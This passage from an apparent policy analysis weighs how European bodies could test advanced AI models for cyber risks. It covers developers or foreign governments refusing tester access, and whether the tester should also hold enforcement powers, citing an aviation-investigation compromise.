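| International body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Governments | The proposal contains no penalty |

Under every European proposal, the AI Office is the only body that can order changes to a general-purpose model. Who does the testing mostly affects how early Europe learns about a problem and in how much detail.

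If the US government forbade an American company to give European testers an unreleased model, none of the designs would let Europe overrule it. For a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could threaten a fine or withdrawal from the market, so the company would have something to lose by refusing access. But withdrawal would also take the model away from European users, some of whom may depend on it.

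The Commission has started to plan for such a refusal. It intends to publish a guide in the last quarter of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The guide should include steps to take if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also consider having member states buy access together. The guide would not bind developers, and *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the wider plan as mostly recommendations.

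Europe could also try to make refusal less likely. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by independent experts, one of whom presented it to the AI Board in November, treats guaranteed access to the most advanced AI as a central aim. It concentrates on access to foreign models because developing competitive European ones would be extremely expensive. If the EU negotiated such a guarantee, it could ask for access for testers as well as customers. Customer access doesn't automatically include tester access, since a company may sell a filtered version to everyone without letting testers see the unfiltered one.

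Models that anyone can download are the exception. Any of the proposed bodies could test them without permission, because no government can recall the copies.

### Whether the tester should also be the enforcer

People who want to keep testing separate from enforcement argue that developers will show more to a tester that cannot punish them, an argument also made about sharing AISI's results. Euronews reported in July that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers had so far favoured testing with AISI because it has no regulatory power (reprinted in Outsourcing Today's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

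The opposing argument is that a tester without legal powers can find a dangerous fault and be unable to stop the developer from releasing the model. This is why the signatories of the November letter want the Commission to use its full powers. CEPS likewise wants the testers inside the AI Office because the Office holds the legal powers. Details also get lost when one organisation writes a report and another has to turn it into an order.

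The cases from 2026 support the first argument less than they seem to. ENISA and Germany's BSI, like AISI, have no powers over general-purpose models, yet ENISA waited months for Mythos 5 and BSI got only talks about Mythos Preview. So a lack of powers was not enough to win a developer's trust, and AISI's expertise may explain more of its success. The AI Office's failure to get Mythos in the spring doesn't settle the matter, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

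The planned European evaluator could provide better evidence on whether fear of enforcement keeps developers away. Its reports will usually reach the AI Office, so if it becomes as skilled as AISI and developers still avoid it, that fear is a likely reason.

Findings can also lead to change when the evaluator has no enforcement powers. A developer will often fix a weakness once someone has shown it how the attack works, because it doesn't want customers or newspapers to discover the problem. Powers matter when the fix is expensive, for instance when it would delay a launch by two months while a competitor goes ahead.

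EU aviation law offers a compromise. Air accident investigators are independent of the aviation regulators and do not assign blame, which encourages pilots and airlines to talk to them. But when they recommend a safety measure, the organisation concerned must reply within 90 days and explain what it will do or why it will do nothing. A European AI evaluator could similarly keep most of what it learned confidential, and refer a weakness to the AI Office only if it was serious and the developer had not fixed it by release. The Office would then have to respond within a fixed period. Developers would have a reason to fix faults early, and would know in advance which findings could reach the regulator. The Code's rule on sending reports to the Office would have to change for this to work.

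The EU loses little by separating evaluation from enforcement before a model is released, because the AI Office probably has no enforcement powers at that stage. Once the model is on the market, the Office will still need its own testers or experts it has appointed before it can order better safeguards, however good the separate evaluator is.
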